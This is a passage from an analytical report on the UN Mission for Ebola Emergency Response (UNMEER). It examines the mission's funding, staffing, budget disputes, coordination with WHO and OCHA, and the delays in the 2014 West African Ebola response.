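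Voluntary money came more slowly. The trust fund that Ban had promised in his September letter disbursed over $105.5 million between 1 November and 1 January. If UNMEER had depended on the fund alone, it might have had to wait through October for money.

Ten special measures also helped UNMEER start quickly. These were temporary exceptions to the UN's rules on hiring, buying and disposing of assets. The UN had no standing set of exceptions for emergencies, so UNMEER had to ask for its own, much as other recent crisis missions had. The UN later judged that the measures were vital to the rapid deployment and that they had let the mission recruit a significant number of people. The authority to buy and give away equipment was especially useful because partners needed vehicles and supplies immediately.

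That authority also led to disorderly handling of property. UNMEER passed 297 assets and 21,991 expendable items to other organisations, but formal approval came only in August 2015, after the mission had closed. The UN attributed this to urgent needs and the mission's short life, and admitted that UNMEER had started with too few staff who knew how to manage property. It's hard to be very critical of the delay, since keeping every ambulance in Accra until its paperwork was complete would have been worse.

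UNMEER also saved time by borrowing from UN peacekeeping missions. The mission in Liberia supplied people, engineering and transport, and those in Côte d'Ivoire and Mali helped on a smaller scale. But the benefit varied by country. In Liberia, the UN could use peacekeepers' equipment against Ebola even before UNMEER existed. Sierra Leone had no peacekeeping mission, though it had strong British support. Guinea had neither, and Lupel and Snyder report that, by some accounts, this slowed the response there.

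UNMEER obtained aircraft through standby contracts that the UN Secretariat had already signed with air operators and could activate immediately. It added planes and helicopters from peacekeeping missions in the region. This was quicker than expanding the UN Humanitarian Air Service, which normally flies aid workers and was already operating there but would have needed extra donations to grow. UNMEER's air service and the Humanitarian Air Service together made 2,078 flights, carrying 10,346 passengers, up to February 2015. Staff of specialized agencies couldn't use the two services' shared booking system, even though the operation relied on one of those agencies, WHO, for medical expertise.

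The World Food Programme, the UN's food agency, already had a humanitarian depot in Accra. In his published September letter, Ban said he planned to use it as the hub for a central system to buy and distribute supplies. The depot and the air link from Accra helped people and goods get into the affected countries. The central buying system worked less well, and UNMEER soon found that other UN bodies, which already had suppliers of protective clothing, were better at buying it.

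These advantages required little that was new in September, because the contracts, the depot, the peacekeepers' vehicles and the rule for unforeseen spending all existed before the epidemic.

### What slowed it

The UN was much less prepared to find people than vehicles. The Secretariat keeps rosters of vetted candidates it can deploy quickly, but these rosters had no suitable specialists for several of the most important jobs, including epidemiology, anthropology and patient case management. Its hiring procedures also made it hard to bring in outside specialists at short notice for brief assignments.

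The special measures, ten exceptions to the hiring rules, could speed up hiring only once the mission knew whom it wanted. In its lessons-learned exercise, the United Nations found that UNMEER couldn't make full use of them because it lacked a staffing strategy that set out which posts to fill first.

UNMEER therefore turned to other UN bodies for the staff it needed. But specialized agencies have their own staff rules, which didn't always match the Secretariat's, and in some cases no agreement on lending staff existed before the crisis. Officials had to work out the terms during the epidemic. Borrowing worked better where arrangements already existed. UNMEER found coordination experts through OCHA's system for sending extra staff to emergencies, and OCHA also sent its own assessment teams to Accra, Liberia and Mali.

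In its report to the UN General Assembly, the advisory committee recommended that the mission keep using people on short-term loan until its lifespan became clearer, and insisted on strict compliance with the staff rules. Both requests were reasonable for a body whose job is to watch spending, but they were hard to reconcile because loans were the arrangement in which different agencies' rules conflicted.

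The third obstacle was the lack of guaranteed medical evacuation, which was still putting recruits off. Moving an Ebola patient requires a specially equipped aircraft and a country that will admit the patient. Ban and his deputy, along with Chan, Malcorra and Nabarro, pressed governments for help, but governments agreed to take patients only case by case. The UN never got a standing agreement for its infected staff.

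By the end of 2014, 678 health workers had caught Ebola and 380 of them had died. Seven UN personnel had also been infected. In January 2015 the United Nations reported that it had secured a sustainable medical evacuation process, with help from member states and commercial partners. That process could still have handled evacuations one patient at a time, without standing agreements. It was much less useful in September, when the mission was trying to persuade people to sign up.

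These obstacles were most damaging far from the capitals. UNMEER struggled to find field crisis managers who had the right skills and were willing to go, and some of those it sent lacked the experience or seniority to coordinate other organisations. In December the 21 field crisis managers made up a tenth of the mission.

### The budget and the objections to it

In the first budget report (A/69/404), Ban asked for $49,943,600 for the period from 19 September to 31 December 2014. He wanted to create 283 temporary positions, including 93 in Accra and 52 in each of the three affected countries. About $44.3 million of the total was for costs other than salaries, including $17.5 million for supplies, services and equipment, $9.1 million for air transport and $5.2 million for medical costs.

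In November Ban submitted a fuller budget, document A/69/590, which asked for $189.6 million up to the end of 2015, including the first three months. This was almost four times the earlier request but covered a period more than four times as long, so the request per day fell from about $480,000 to about $400,000. The number of positions, excluding support staff at headquarters in New York, rose by about two-fifths, to 376.

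The governments had complained about the first plan and were no happier with the second. At the December meeting described in the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Concerned by Top-Heavy Structure, Resource Distribution in Ebola Response Mission*, the chair of the advisory committee, Carlos Ruiz Massieu, said the proposal lacked the detail the Assembly needed for an informed decision. It didn't explain how UNMEER's coordinating role fitted with the work of WHO and the World Food Programme, or separate the cost of running the mission from the cost of its operations against Ebola.

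Ruiz Massieu's sharpest criticism was of the mission's design. The committee thought Ban's staff had modelled it on a typical long-term field operation, although the mission had one objective and 30-, 60- and 90-day targets. The committee wanted fewer positions, questioned how many were in Accra, and suggested paying neighbouring missions for services instead. It also noted that the mission's budget was seven times OCHA's share of the UN's regular budget for the same two years.

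It recommended authority to spend $104.6 million up to 30 June 2015, including the roughly $50 million already granted. This was about 10% less than Ban had requested for the same period. It also wanted a separate account for the money and a more detailed budget to follow.

The African Group and the wider Group of 77, which represents developing countries, agreed that too much money was going to senior posts and overheads and too little to patients, but they drew a different conclusion and wanted the mission to have secure funding. Bolivia, speaking for the Group of 77, opposed another temporary extension and wanted the Assembly to adopt a proper budget for the full period once Ban had corrected the mission's structure. The African Group, which included the countries closest to the epidemic and was among the strongest critics of the mission's design, would also support a budget if he made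 major changes.

The United Nations reported that the Fifth Committee adopted the advisory committee's figure and asked the Assembly to authorise $104.58 million. That month the Assembly also encouraged Ban to move resources from the Accra headquarters to the front lines.

He made some of the changes in the third budget report (A/69/842) in March 2015, which planned for the mission to shrink and abolished ten director-level posts. In May the UN's Controller, Bettina Tucci Bartsiotas, told the Fifth Committee that the response needed another $88.1 million, according to the United Nations. Of this, $81.9 million was for support in the affected countries, $2.7 million for Nabarro's office and $3.5 million for 25 support staff. Delegates were still complaining about the cost of senior posts.

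The critics were probably right about the structure, since Ban's own lessons-learned exercise later found unanimous support for a much smaller headquarters in Accra. But their objections don't seem to have delayed the start. They openly disliked his plan but still gave him the first $49.9 million, and argued about it once he had people in the field. Insisting on settling the structure first would have delayed the money until December at the earliest.

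### Whether the mission came too late

Lupel and Snyder describe the start-up as perhaps fast by UN standards but not ideal in the circumstances. They report that some responders resent any measure of success that starts with UNMEER's deployment, because they had already been fighting the epidemic for months. How much of the delay can be attributed to the mission depends on the date from which it is measured.

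The Assembly voted 180 days after WHO's announcement in March. If the mission then needed six to eight weeks to reach full capacity, those 180 days made up between 76% and 81% of the total delay from announcement to full capacity. If it wasn't at full capacity until the start of January, the share is 63%. Either way, most of the delay came before UNMEER existed, including the 138 days before WHO declared an emergency.

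Ban had no authority over WHO, so a fairer test of his own performance starts with the declaration on 8 August. By that measure, the UN's own response looks much slower. The vote came 42 days after the declaration, and full capacity took another 42 to 56 days, so roughly half the delay came after the vote. If full capacity came only in January, that share was about 70%.

If Ban had proposed the mission on the day of WHO's declaration, and approval and start-up had taken as long as they did, UNMEER would have reached full capacity 37 days earlier, between 24 September and 8 October. With cases doubling every three weeks, they would more than triple in 37 days. To save as much time through better rosters and ready-made loan agreements, the UN would have had to cut the start-up from eight weeks to under three.

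However, he probably could not have got the mission approved in early August. The case count was much lower, WHO was still leading the response, and the heads of the humanitarian agencies confirmed it in that role the same month. The September vote was quick largely because the case numbers had become so frightening. The same governments might have been less willing to support an earlier proposal, and persuading them would have taken some of the 37 days.

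The delay after the vote also mattered more in some places than others. In Liberia, where the peacekeepers' equipment was already at hand, weekly cases fell from more than 450 in mid-September to 31 in the last week of December. Sierra Leone reported 537 cases in the last week of November. According to the United Nations, four of its districts, including those around the capital, had missed the 60-day target for isolating patients, largely because they had too few treatment facilities. The operation to add beds there, run by the government with UNMEER's help, began on 17 December, 89 days after the Assembly's vote.

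## Command and coordination: how the mission ran the UN response

With about 211 people at its peak, UNMEER was far too small to trace contacts and bury the dead across three countries by itself. Most of its work was getting other organisations to act, either by command or by coordination. Command is the authority to give another body orders it must follow, while coordination is agreement among bodies that keep their own authority. The difference matters most when the bodies disagree, because a commander can settle the question but a coordinator has to persuade them. If persuasion fails, each body does what it thinks best.

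In the letter that the United Nations circulated on 18 September, Ban wrote that the mission would "lead the response at the operational level", give strategic direction to the UN system and its partners on the ground, and work "closely and in a coordinated manner" with the UN offices already there. He didn't explain what would happen if one of those offices refused to follow the mission's direction.

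The mission's early description of itself suggested that it would command the response. In a press release of 26 October, UNMEER (2014) wrote that WHO was responsible for health strategy and that other UN agencies would act "under the overall leadership and direction of UNMEER". But the head of mission had little authority to direct them. Ban couldn't direct WHO, so he couldn't delegate the power to do so. The heads of the other agencies had agreed in September to work under the mission's leadership, but they kept their own staff and budgets. Each of the three governments had the final decision on strategy in its own country, as UNMEER (2014) had acknowledged on 18 October. The head of mission formally commanded only his own staff and the vehicles, aircraft and money that the mission controlled, and he needed the consent of the agencies and governments for everything else.

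Ban's office partly made up for this. From October 2014 until the mission closed, it ran an oversight mechanism through which it dealt regularly with the heads of the main agencies and UN departments. The mission's leaders could take a problem directly to that office, which could then raise it with the head of the agency concerned. This still didn't give the mission command, at least over WHO, but an agency's country director would have found it harder to ignore a request that headquarters might repeat a few days later.

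### Who answered to whom

| Level | Post | Main job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York | Secretary-General and his Executive Office | Oversee the response and resolve problems with the heads of agencies |
| Global | Special Envoy on Ebola | Strategy, fundraising and advocacy, outside the mission's chain of command |
| Region | Head of mission, in Accra | Run the UN's operations and report directly to Ban |
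| Country | Ebola Crisis Managers | Deal with the government, donors and UN agencies |
| District | Field crisis managers | Coordinate the organisations working locally |

The head of mission was an Under-Secretary-General, and the Ebola Crisis Managers were Assistant Secretaries-General, one rank below. These are high ranks for a small organisation. The United Nations defended them in its lessons-learned report, arguing that the holders had to deal with presidents and the heads of other UN bodies.

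Trouble was most likely between Nabarro, the Special Envoy, and Banbury, the first head of mission. Officials told the budget advisory committee that Nabarro and WHO set the strategy and targets, which left Banbury to carry out a plan he didn't control. In its report to the General Assembly on 30 September, the committee remarked on the number of senior officials in leadership roles and said it wanted the Secretary-General to set out who was accountable for what.

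According to the lessons-learned report, the two posts worked well together. Nabarro mostly dealt with donors, governments and the public, while the head of mission managed the UN's work in the region. The division was less clear at first, because the mission had no senior WHO official permanently in Accra and Nabarro often supplied the medical strategy in the region.

### The Accra conference

Between 15 and 18 October, UNMEER held a planning conference at its headquarters. UNMEER listed Malcorra, Chan, Nabarro, Banbury and Ertharin Cousin, the head of the World Food Programme, among those present. The World Bank, the US disease-control agency and Britain's development ministry also sent officials. The participants produced an operational framework that settled which UN body would lead each part of the response.

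The framework had four main lines of action: finding cases and tracing their contacts, treating patients, burying the dead safely, and working with communities. WHO led most of the health work. UNICEF led on persuading communities to change risky behaviour. The UN Development Programme organised pay for response workers, and Lupel and Snyder report that it linked nearly 38,000 health workers to cash or electronic payment schemes. The World Food Programme (2015) described its role as an "enabler", supplying logistics and infrastructure to everyone else.

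Under the framework, UNMEER's job was to spot gaps and get the best-placed organisation to fill them, a role the UN called "facilitator". The participants adopted the framework unanimously, as equals would, whereas a commander wouldn't have needed a vote. So four weeks after the Assembly approved a mission whose founding letter included "operational direction", the UN had settled, at least on paper, on something much closer to coordination.

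UNMEER and the World Food Programme (WFP) divided logistics work unusually precisely. WFP ran the whole supply chain in all the affected countries, and UNMEER supplemented it. Sinha (2015), the mission's former director of support, told a conference that UNMEER provided communications links as far as the forward logistics bases, the supply points outside the capitals, and that agencies led by WFP took over beyond them. The two organisations also pooled their aircraft under one schedule, with four planes from the UN Humanitarian Air Service and three planes and five helicopters from UNMEER.

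Responsibility for medical and social work was less clearly divided. Sinha's organisation chart shows units within UNMEER for case finding, case management, safe burials and community engagement, the same four areas the framework had assigned to agencies. He also lists these four among the areas in which the mission never filled some critical vacancies. If it had filled them, its own specialists would have supervised work that other bodies led. The vacancies were a recruitment failure, but they probably also pushed UNMEER into the facilitating role the agencies preferred.

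The three governments saw the framework after the UN had agreed on it. UNMEER named none of their officials among the participants. The following week, Banbury went to Conakry to present the framework to Guinea's president, Alpha Condé, and, according to UNMEER, to "seek agreement on the way forward". He also met the presidents of Liberia and Sierra Leone, and UNMEER promised to revise the framework in light of their advice. This order was awkward for a mission whose first principle was to reinforce government leadership, though the agencies could hardly tell a president what to expect from the UN until they had agreed on it themselves.

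### How the UN reviewed its own mission

Most of the evidence on how well these arrangements worked comes from the lessons-learned exercise, which Ban's staff carried out from September to December 2015 with the International Peace Institute, a New York think tank. They were responding to the UN General Assembly's *Special subjects relating to the programme budget for the biennium 2014–2015* (2015), a resolution of 25 June in which the Assembly asked for details of the mission's coordination with the rest of the UN, the three governments and others.

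According to the United Nations, the researchers reviewed documents and carried out 175 interviews without attributing anyone's remarks. They then tested their findings at three round tables, which the institute moderated:

- On 15 October, ambassadors from 22 member states that had taken part in the response met in New York.
- On 22 October, twenty heads of UN bodies and departments met there with all three former heads of the mission.
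- On 3 and 4 November, 40 people met in Dakar, including officials from the affected countries, front-line charities, donors and regional UN staff.

Visits to Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone followed from 6 to 15 November, a little over three months after the mission had closed.

This was a serious inquiry, and Ban told respondents that its purpose was not to validate UNMEER. But his Executive Office was reviewing a mission that he had proposed and the office had overseen. Malcorra, who ran the office, is among those Lupel and Snyder thank for their part in the study. One published finding is that the office's management of the crisis was "integral" to quick action and strong direction. That may be true, but the office's review of its own work can't establish it.

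The interviewees had interests too. UN agencies had reason to conclude that the mission did best when it left the work to them. The report also doesn't break down its 175 interviews by organisation, and it describes how common opinions were with words such as "widespread" and "overwhelmingly", so readers can't tell whether a finding reflects the views of 20 people or 150.

Lupel and Snyder's study, which the institute had promised to publish independently, is only a partly separate check because it used the same round tables and field research as the other account. Lupel and Snyder added outside evaluations and their own interviews with senior UN officials, but where the two accounts agree, it is often because both drew on the same conversations.

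Findings deserve the most weight when they went against the interests of the people who reported them. Ban's staff had no reason to invent complaints about the mission's design. Agency heads praised the layer of officials that Ban had placed above their country staff, though they had little reason to do so.

### Strong in the capitals, weak in the districts

They praised the Ebola Crisis Managers. Each manager gave the government a single contact for everything the UN was doing, which sped up decisions, and could get a meeting with senior ministers more easily than an ordinary UN coordinator could. The managers also smoothed over disagreements between partners and represented the UN's agencies to donors. Lupel and Snyder report that each could spend $1 million on small, urgent projects, such as setting up treatment units or paying response workers.

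When Ban's staff planned UNMEER's closure, all the heads of UN agencies argued for keeping the Crisis Managers, who stayed on for a time after the mission closed. The agencies' wish to keep working with these officials is better evidence of the managers' value than any interview.

Governments credited UNMEER with helping make national Ebola operations centres work. It introduced daily meetings at which responders shared information and took decisions, and paid for staff in the situation rooms. In Sierra Leone it helped find office space where organisations could work side by side.

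The mission's logistics record was good but uneven. Helicopters and vehicles took epidemiologists and supplies to the districts. But UN agencies had also expected UNMEER to provide a complete platform for their field staff, and the United Nations found that this "did not fully materialize".

Coordination in the districts was the clearest failure. The field crisis managers had the difficult job of getting charities, agencies, local officials and burial teams to work together far from the capital. UNMEER struggled to recruit these managers and never made their role as clear as that of WHO's field coordinators, who often worked in the same area. Some front-line responders told researchers they had only peripheral contact with the mission's staff.

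An Ebola Crisis Manager had a high rank and direct access to the president's office, and could call on Ban's office for help. A field crisis manager had much less rank, access and support, and in a district, knowing the local organisations and running meetings well mattered more. The mission's main advantage was political access, which was most useful in the capitals.

### The change of method from December 2014

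In its first months, UNMEER operated like the headquarters of a peacekeeping mission. Banbury and many of the mission's planners came from the UN departments that run peacekeeping. They made the main decisions centrally and relied more on advice from senior WHO officials than on information from the field. Charities, local civil society groups and representatives of the affected communities were largely absent from the early consultations. Lupel and Snyder report "resentment and harsh criticism" from partners in the field.

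The mission started to change course in December 2014 under pressure from front-line UN agencies, which acted partly through the oversight mechanism in Ban's office. On 9 December Ban told the Security Council that he intended to appoint a new head of mission, according to the United Nations' *Letters exchanged between the Secretary-General and the President of the Security Council*. His choice, Ould Cheikh Ahmed, took over in January with the slogan "Countries–Communities–Coordination". In February the mission set up a Coordination Board, which gave the front-line agencies a part in its main decisions. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies also had a seat.

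Lupel and Snyder see it as a strength that the mission moved in stages, from central direction during the rapid build-up to shared decisions once the equipment was in place, and they recommend the same sequencing for future missions. The mission was flexible, but their account makes the change sound more deliberate than it was. UNMEER consulted more widely because the people it had left out complained. The Board arrived when most of the emergency was over, since more than 70% of the epidemic's eventual reported cases had occurred by the end of December.

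It is harder to say whether the early centralisation was necessary. The ambassadors and agency heads at the two New York round tables both concluded that the response had needed a command structure to make decisions quickly. The summer's events support them, because WHO and the other agencies had spent months consulting one another without settling who should act. But the fastest parts of UNMEER's start-up involved things it controlled outright, such as aircraft, vehicles and money from the UN budget. It could have run those centrally and still asked the charities already treating patients what they needed. The United Nations itself concluded that good coordination strengthens command, and nothing in the early months suggests that ignoring partners saved much time.

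Some of the friction came from the peacekeeping model itself, and better working relations in Accra would not have fixed it. Sinha reports that the mission had difficulty adapting peacekeeping structures to a medical emergency and fitting old peacekeeping models to UN agencies. He also describes conflicting policies on communications equipment, and delays to urgent payments because not all the bodies involved used the Secretariat's accounting system.

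### Sierra Leone's Western Area and Mali

The success respondents cited most often was the Western Area Surge, the December operation to find and isolate more patients in and around Freetown. The United Nations dates it to November, presumably because preparations began then.

UNMEER sent a dedicated team that included senior WHO specialists. It flew in ambulances and moved a European Union laboratory from Liberia, where cases were falling. It also checked that the parts of the plan worked together, since extra beds are of little use if laboratories can't test patients quickly or families won't report the sick. The mission moved away from building large treatment units, which were poorly suited to an epidemic that kept moving.

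In this case UNMEER did what the Accra framework had described. The government led, other organisations did most of the treatment, and the mission filled gaps with resources from across the border. A purely national coordinator in Freetown would have had no authority to move a laboratory out of Monrovia. The response was slow, though, since Freetown's shortage of beds had been obvious for weeks.

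The response in Mali showed the same regional advantage on a smaller scale. When Ebola reached Mali and its government asked for help, UNMEER could open an office there without a new mandate. It immediately moved equipment and staff from Liberia, and Mali contained its outbreak quickly. The United Nations cites this as evidence that its cross-border work was valuable. The case is much better evidence that a regional mission can move resources quickly than that the office helped contain the outbreak. The evidence on containment is weak because Mali's government led the response and nobody can say how it would have fared without the office.

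UNMEER moved its equipment to Mali with support from the Logistics Cluster, which is part of the cluster system that critics say the mission bypassed.

### One design for three countries

Ban had promised in September to tailor the response to each country. But his first staffing plan gave Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone 52 posts each, although they needed quite different things from the UN.

Lupel and Snyder note strong national leadership in Liberia. The Ebola Crisis Manager there joined both the UN country team, made up of the heads of UN agencies in the country, and the senior management of the UN peacekeeping mission, so UNMEER fitted into existing structures better than it did elsewhere. With the US military also building treatment units in Liberia, it is unclear how much a separate team of 52 could add.

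Britain was the dominant outside partner in Sierra Leone. When Banbury visited Freetown in October, he saw a safe-burial operations room that the government ran with help from Britain's development ministry and the Africa Governance Initiative, a charity founded by former prime minister Tony Blair. UNMEER was most useful in Sierra Leone when it supplied what the British and the government lacked, as it did in December.

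Guinea had no comparable partner, so it most needed someone to bring the donors together. UNMEER set up a donor coordination group there, where its Crisis Manager represented the UN's agencies. If the mission had followed Ban's principle from the start, it would probably have put its largest team in Guinea and a much smaller one in Liberia.

The planners had some excuse, because they had little time, they were working from New York, and Liberia had the fastest-growing epidemic in September. An equal split is also easier to defend to three presidents. The mission adjusted later, moving staff and equipment in April 2015 for a push to end transmission before the rainy season. But the budget advisory committee's May report, the United Nations' *Revised estimates relating to the programme budget for the biennium 2014-2015* (2015), still listed proposed transfers from Accra and Liberia to Guinea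 and Sierra Leone.

### The headquarters in Accra

The most visible criticism of UNMEER was about its headquarters in Accra, because Ghana had no Ebola. Humanitarian workers expect the people in charge of an emergency to be close to it, and peacekeeping missions base themselves in the country where they work. Officials from the three affected countries, along with several partner organisations, told the review that a base in one of those countries would have allowed quicker decisions.

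Ban had practical reasons for ruling out a base in one of the three countries. Airlines were cancelling flights and recruits were afraid of infection, so the mission might have struggled to get staff to a headquarters in Monrovia or Freetown. Accra had the depot, the air link and the support of Ghana's government. Choosing one of the three countries would also have put a body serving three governments in the capital of one of them.

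These are good reasons for starting in Accra, but they don't explain why so many people stayed there. The first plan put 93 posts at the headquarters, almost as many as in two country offices combined. The depot and the air link needed logistics staff, not a large planning office. The location was defensible in September 2014 but much less so by December. Once flights were running reliably, the senior staff could have moved closer to the outbreak and left a transit hub behind, as UNMEER eventually did in spring 2015.

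### The dispute over OCHA

Suerie Moon and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet* in 2015 for an independent panel on the Ebola response, argued that creating UNMEER bypassed OCHA and further blurred responsibility for the international effort (quoted in Lupel and Snyder). The practical complaint was that responders had to learn new procedures during the epidemic even though OCHA had familiar ones ready.

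The United Nations reports that OCHA had supported the response since March 2014 and that more than 140 of its staff later worked through UNMEER, WHO and the resident coordinators who lead UN agencies in each country. OCHA didn't send the numbers or the specialists it would have sent to a level-three emergency, because the Inter-Agency Standing Committee had not declared one. The heads of the humanitarian organisations made that decision, not UNMEER.

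UNMEER was not able to command the UN agencies. This weakens its defenders' argument that OCHA, which coordinates by consent, also couldn't have provided the command that seemed necessary in the crisis.

OCHA was a doubtful choice to lead the response, but there is a strong case that UNMEER should have used OCHA's tools. OCHA had no more medical expertise than UNMEER and less access to presidents, and the humanitarian organisations had shown little wish to take charge. However, it keeps lists of experienced field coordinators, the people UNMEER couldn't find, and it knows how to track where donors' money goes. National officials complained that UNMEER did too little of that tracking in their countries. When WHO took over the remaining work in August 2015, OCHA took on coordination in the field, so the arrangement was feasible, although there were far fewer cases by then.

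### Charities and the unclear mandate

Non-governmental organisations had good reason to expect a place in UNMEER's plans. Ban's founding letter included them among the bodies the mission would bring together, and in November 2014 he told the General Assembly that UNMEER would lead the efforts of international and local organisations. The president of Médecins Sans Frontières, which had been treating Ebola patients since spring 2014, still believed in March 2015 that UNMEER was supposed to coordinate charities on the ground, according to research by Dubois and Wake that Lupel and Snyder cite.

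Apart from the Red Cross federation, humanitarian organisations generally told the review that they had too little contact with UNMEER. The official reply is that UNMEER's task was to coordinate the UN system, and that charities had other channels. They belonged to the Global Ebola Response Coalition (2014), a forum for everyone involved in the response, including governments and companies, and Banbury met their representatives on his October tour. But a conference call is a poor substitute for a say in what happens in a particular district, and coalition participants were still asking in November how far the UN worked with them.

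This criticism is the hardest to answer. A mission can reasonably coordinate only UN bodies, but then its founder shouldn't promise that it will lead everyone else, and someone else has to coordinate the charities. Because the mission had taken over as lead coordinator and worked outside the cluster system, nobody was clearly responsible for coordinating them.

Confusion over the mandate affected the UN's own staff as well. Ban gave the mission five priorities: halt transmission, care for patients, keep essential services going, help maintain stability and protect countries still free of Ebola. Agencies took this to mean that UNMEER might help keep schools and ordinary clinics running, but it had neither the money nor the expertise to do so. The United Nations describes a "severe disconnect" between what people expected of the mission and what it could do.

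Participants at the Accra conference limited UNMEER to the emergency work and left the longer-term priorities to the agencies and to Nabarro's wider strategy. They settled this quickly, within a month of the vote, and a small mission was right to concentrate on the epidemic. But word of the decision spread slowly because UNMEER had few communications staff in the affected countries, so people in the districts could go on believing that the mission had the broader role described in Ban's letter.

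### Information management and the internal audit

UNMEER also took on work that other UN bodies could do better. The lessons-learned report gives information management as its example, which meant collecting, checking and sharing data on patients, beds, burials and supplies. The report cites an audit by the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), the UN's internal auditor.

OIOS rated the results "partially satisfactory", according to the published summary of its *Audit of the United Nations Mission for Ebola Emergency Response* (2015). It made two important recommendations, both of which management carried out, and none that it classed as critical.

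UNMEER can also defend itself by pointing to Ban's founding letter, which made the mission responsible for collecting, analysing and presenting comprehensive information on the epidemic and the response, including gaps in activities or resources. To find those gaps, UNMEER needed a picture of the whole response, which no single agency had. By November it had built a dashboard to track progress against the 30-60-90-day plan. According to the Global Ebola Response Coalition, its chair introduced the dashboard as extremely useful but warned that the data were "not completely reliable".

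The agencies objected to UNMEER doing technical work in which they had more experience and already had people in place. The mission could have let them collect and check the figures and only combined the results, which would still have shown where beds or burial teams were missing. It earned praise when it worked this way, bringing in outside statisticians to study the epidemic's likely course and anthropologists to advise on dealing with communities. The mistake therefore began with Ban's letter, in which he assigned the mission the whole task without separating data collection from data use.

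## Overlap with the World Health Organization

Ban's founding letter left WHO in the lead on all health issues and placed the UN's Ebola work in West Africa under the mission's leadership. Most of the work against Ebola was health work, so two bodies had a claim to lead it. Critics call this overlap, but the word covers three separate problems:

- **Overlapping mandates:** two bodies have formal responsibility for the same thing.
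- **Duplicated tasks:** two bodies do the same work.
- **Unclear final authority:** two bodies disagree, and nobody knows whose decision stands.

Overlapping mandates, duplicated work and unclear authority can each occur without the others. For example, two bodies with the same mandate can agree to divide the work, while two with different mandates can still both count the same hospital beds. Duplication mostly wastes people and money, but unclear authority is more dangerous in an epidemic because a dispute can delay a decision while cases multiply.

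### Mandates and tasks

UNMEER's mandate overlapped with WHO's. UNMEER couldn't pursue its first two priorities, halting transmission and caring for patients, without dealing with health issues. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts who reviewed WHO's performance, pointed out that WHO already had a mandate to run an operational response. The panel described WHO's main role in health emergencies as coordination, which was also UNMEER's main role.

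WHO and UNMEER duplicated less of each other's work than they appeared to. According to Lupel and Snyder, WHO kept the lead within the mission on finding cases, laboratory services, patient care, buying supplies for treatment units, training health workers and managing technical information. A WHO director also oversaw the mission's health section. So WHO staff inside UNMEER did some of the health work that seemed to come from a second body.

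UNMEER most clearly duplicated WHO's work in managing information, which was one of WHO's responsibilities, and in the districts, where UNMEER's field crisis managers often worked alongside WHO's field coordinators. Both jobs involve finding out what is happening and telling other organisations, and it is hard to separate a health agency's part in that from a general coordinator's.

### The missing deputy

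Ban's planners had intended to provide medical authority through a deputy head of mission nominated by WHO. But at the October conference in Accra, the UN bodies agreed on a different structure, in which Chan's special representative for the Ebola response travelled around the region because the outbreak was moving fast and the strategy had to keep adjusting to local conditions. This helped WHO give advice on the spot, but it created the gap at the Accra headquarters that Nabarro often filled.

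Nabarro was a plausible substitute because he had trained as a physician. But under this arrangement, medical strategy in the autumn of 2014 could come from WHO's travelling representative, the WHO director inside the mission, or an envoy who answered to Ban.

In its lessons-learned report, the United Nations concluded that a WHO deputy in place from the start would have helped the mission direct operations better. The deputy might also have found epidemiologists sooner and kept them longer. The report doesn't describe any medical decision on which WHO and the mission openly clashed, so the main harm was probably slow recruitment and weaker planning.

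A deputy wouldn't have settled who had the final say, though, because Chan still didn't report to Ban. The arrangement worked as long as they agreed.

### How the balance moved towards WHO in 2015

WHO became more prominent in the mission during 2015, especially after Graaff took over in April. By then the treatment units and vehicles were in place, and new cases were scattered across districts instead of concentrated in cities. The main job was to work out who had infected whom, so WHO's experts mapped every possible chain of transmission. Lupel and Snyder write that the mission's centre of gravity shifted from the UN Secretariat towards WHO.

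WHO also began to keep a senior official in the region more consistently, and people interviewed for the lessons-learned exercise rated that official highly effective at adapting the strategy to the epidemic. In August, WHO took over the UN's remaining Ebola work.

This shift fits the view that UNMEER's main advantage over WHO was logistics, which mattered most early on. It also suggests that WHO's medical staff could do the job once they had transport, money and enough colleagues. But they had far fewer cases than in September 2014, so their success in 2015 doesn't prove that WHO could have led the response at the epidemic's peak.

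### Why WHO had not coped

WHO declared an international emergency only after 1,600 people had caught the virus, according to *Protecting humanity from future health crises* (2016), the report of the UN's High-level Panel on the Global Response to Health Crises. Yet WHO had called the outbreak unprecedented at a press conference in April, and experienced staff at headquarters, in the African regional office and in the field had sent warnings. The Interim Assessment Panel could not tell whether the warnings did not reach senior leaders or the leaders did not see their significance.

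The panel attributed much of the delay to WHO's culture. WHO was used to setting technical standards and was reluctant to challenge its member states, some of which at first denied having cases or played down the outbreak. Its leaders seem to have hoped that good diplomacy would be enough. Critics had also attacked WHO for declaring an emergency over H1N1 influenza in 2009, and the rules offered no intermediate level of alert.

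WHO had some good reasons to hesitate. Earlier Ebola outbreaks had been small, the data were poor, and an emergency declaration could damage the economies of three poor countries. The last concern proved justified, as more than 40 countries later imposed travel or trade restrictions beyond what WHO had recommended. But waiting didn't prevent those restrictions, and it allowed the epidemic to grow.

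WHO also had very little emergency capacity. Its regional office for Africa had fewer than ten people in its core team for outbreaks and emergencies, after budget cuts between 2011 and 2013. Less than a quarter of WHO's budget came from assessed contributions, and donors had earmarked most of the rest for their own purposes. Emergency response had no core funding, and WHO's country offices told the panel that emergency money arrived slowly or not at all. WHO was also dealing with polio, avian influenza, Middle East respiratory syndrome, and the humanitarian emergencies in Syria, Iraq, South Sudan and the Central African Republic.

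WHO raised its estimate of its needs from $71 million to $600 million in about a month, an increase of about 8.5-fold. If cases were doubling every three weeks, they would have grown about 2.7-fold in that time. The spread of the virus therefore accounts for only part of the increase, and most of the rest was probably WHO realising that its first plan had been far too small.

Lack of money explains the small team and the slow deployment much better than it explains the late alarm, because declaring an emergency costs almost nothing. WHO's leaders were responsible for the late alarm, while the member states, which had kept WHO's assessed budget flat for years, were largely responsible for its limited capacity. *The Ebola Outbreak*, an article on global health governance, notes that WHO's formal reform programme just before the epidemic consisted mainly of incremental internal changes and included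 budget cuts.

### What three outside reviews concluded

The Interim Assessment Panel, the High-level Panel and a group convened by two universities each reviewed the response. *Will Ebola change the game?* (Moon, Sridhar and colleagues, 2015), published in *The Lancet*, sets out the university group's findings. *Ebola review calls for reforms to boost global outbreak response*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives the group's size. IISD, a sustainable-development institute that reports on UN meetings, lists the High-level Panel's members.

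| Review | Commissioned by | Members | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
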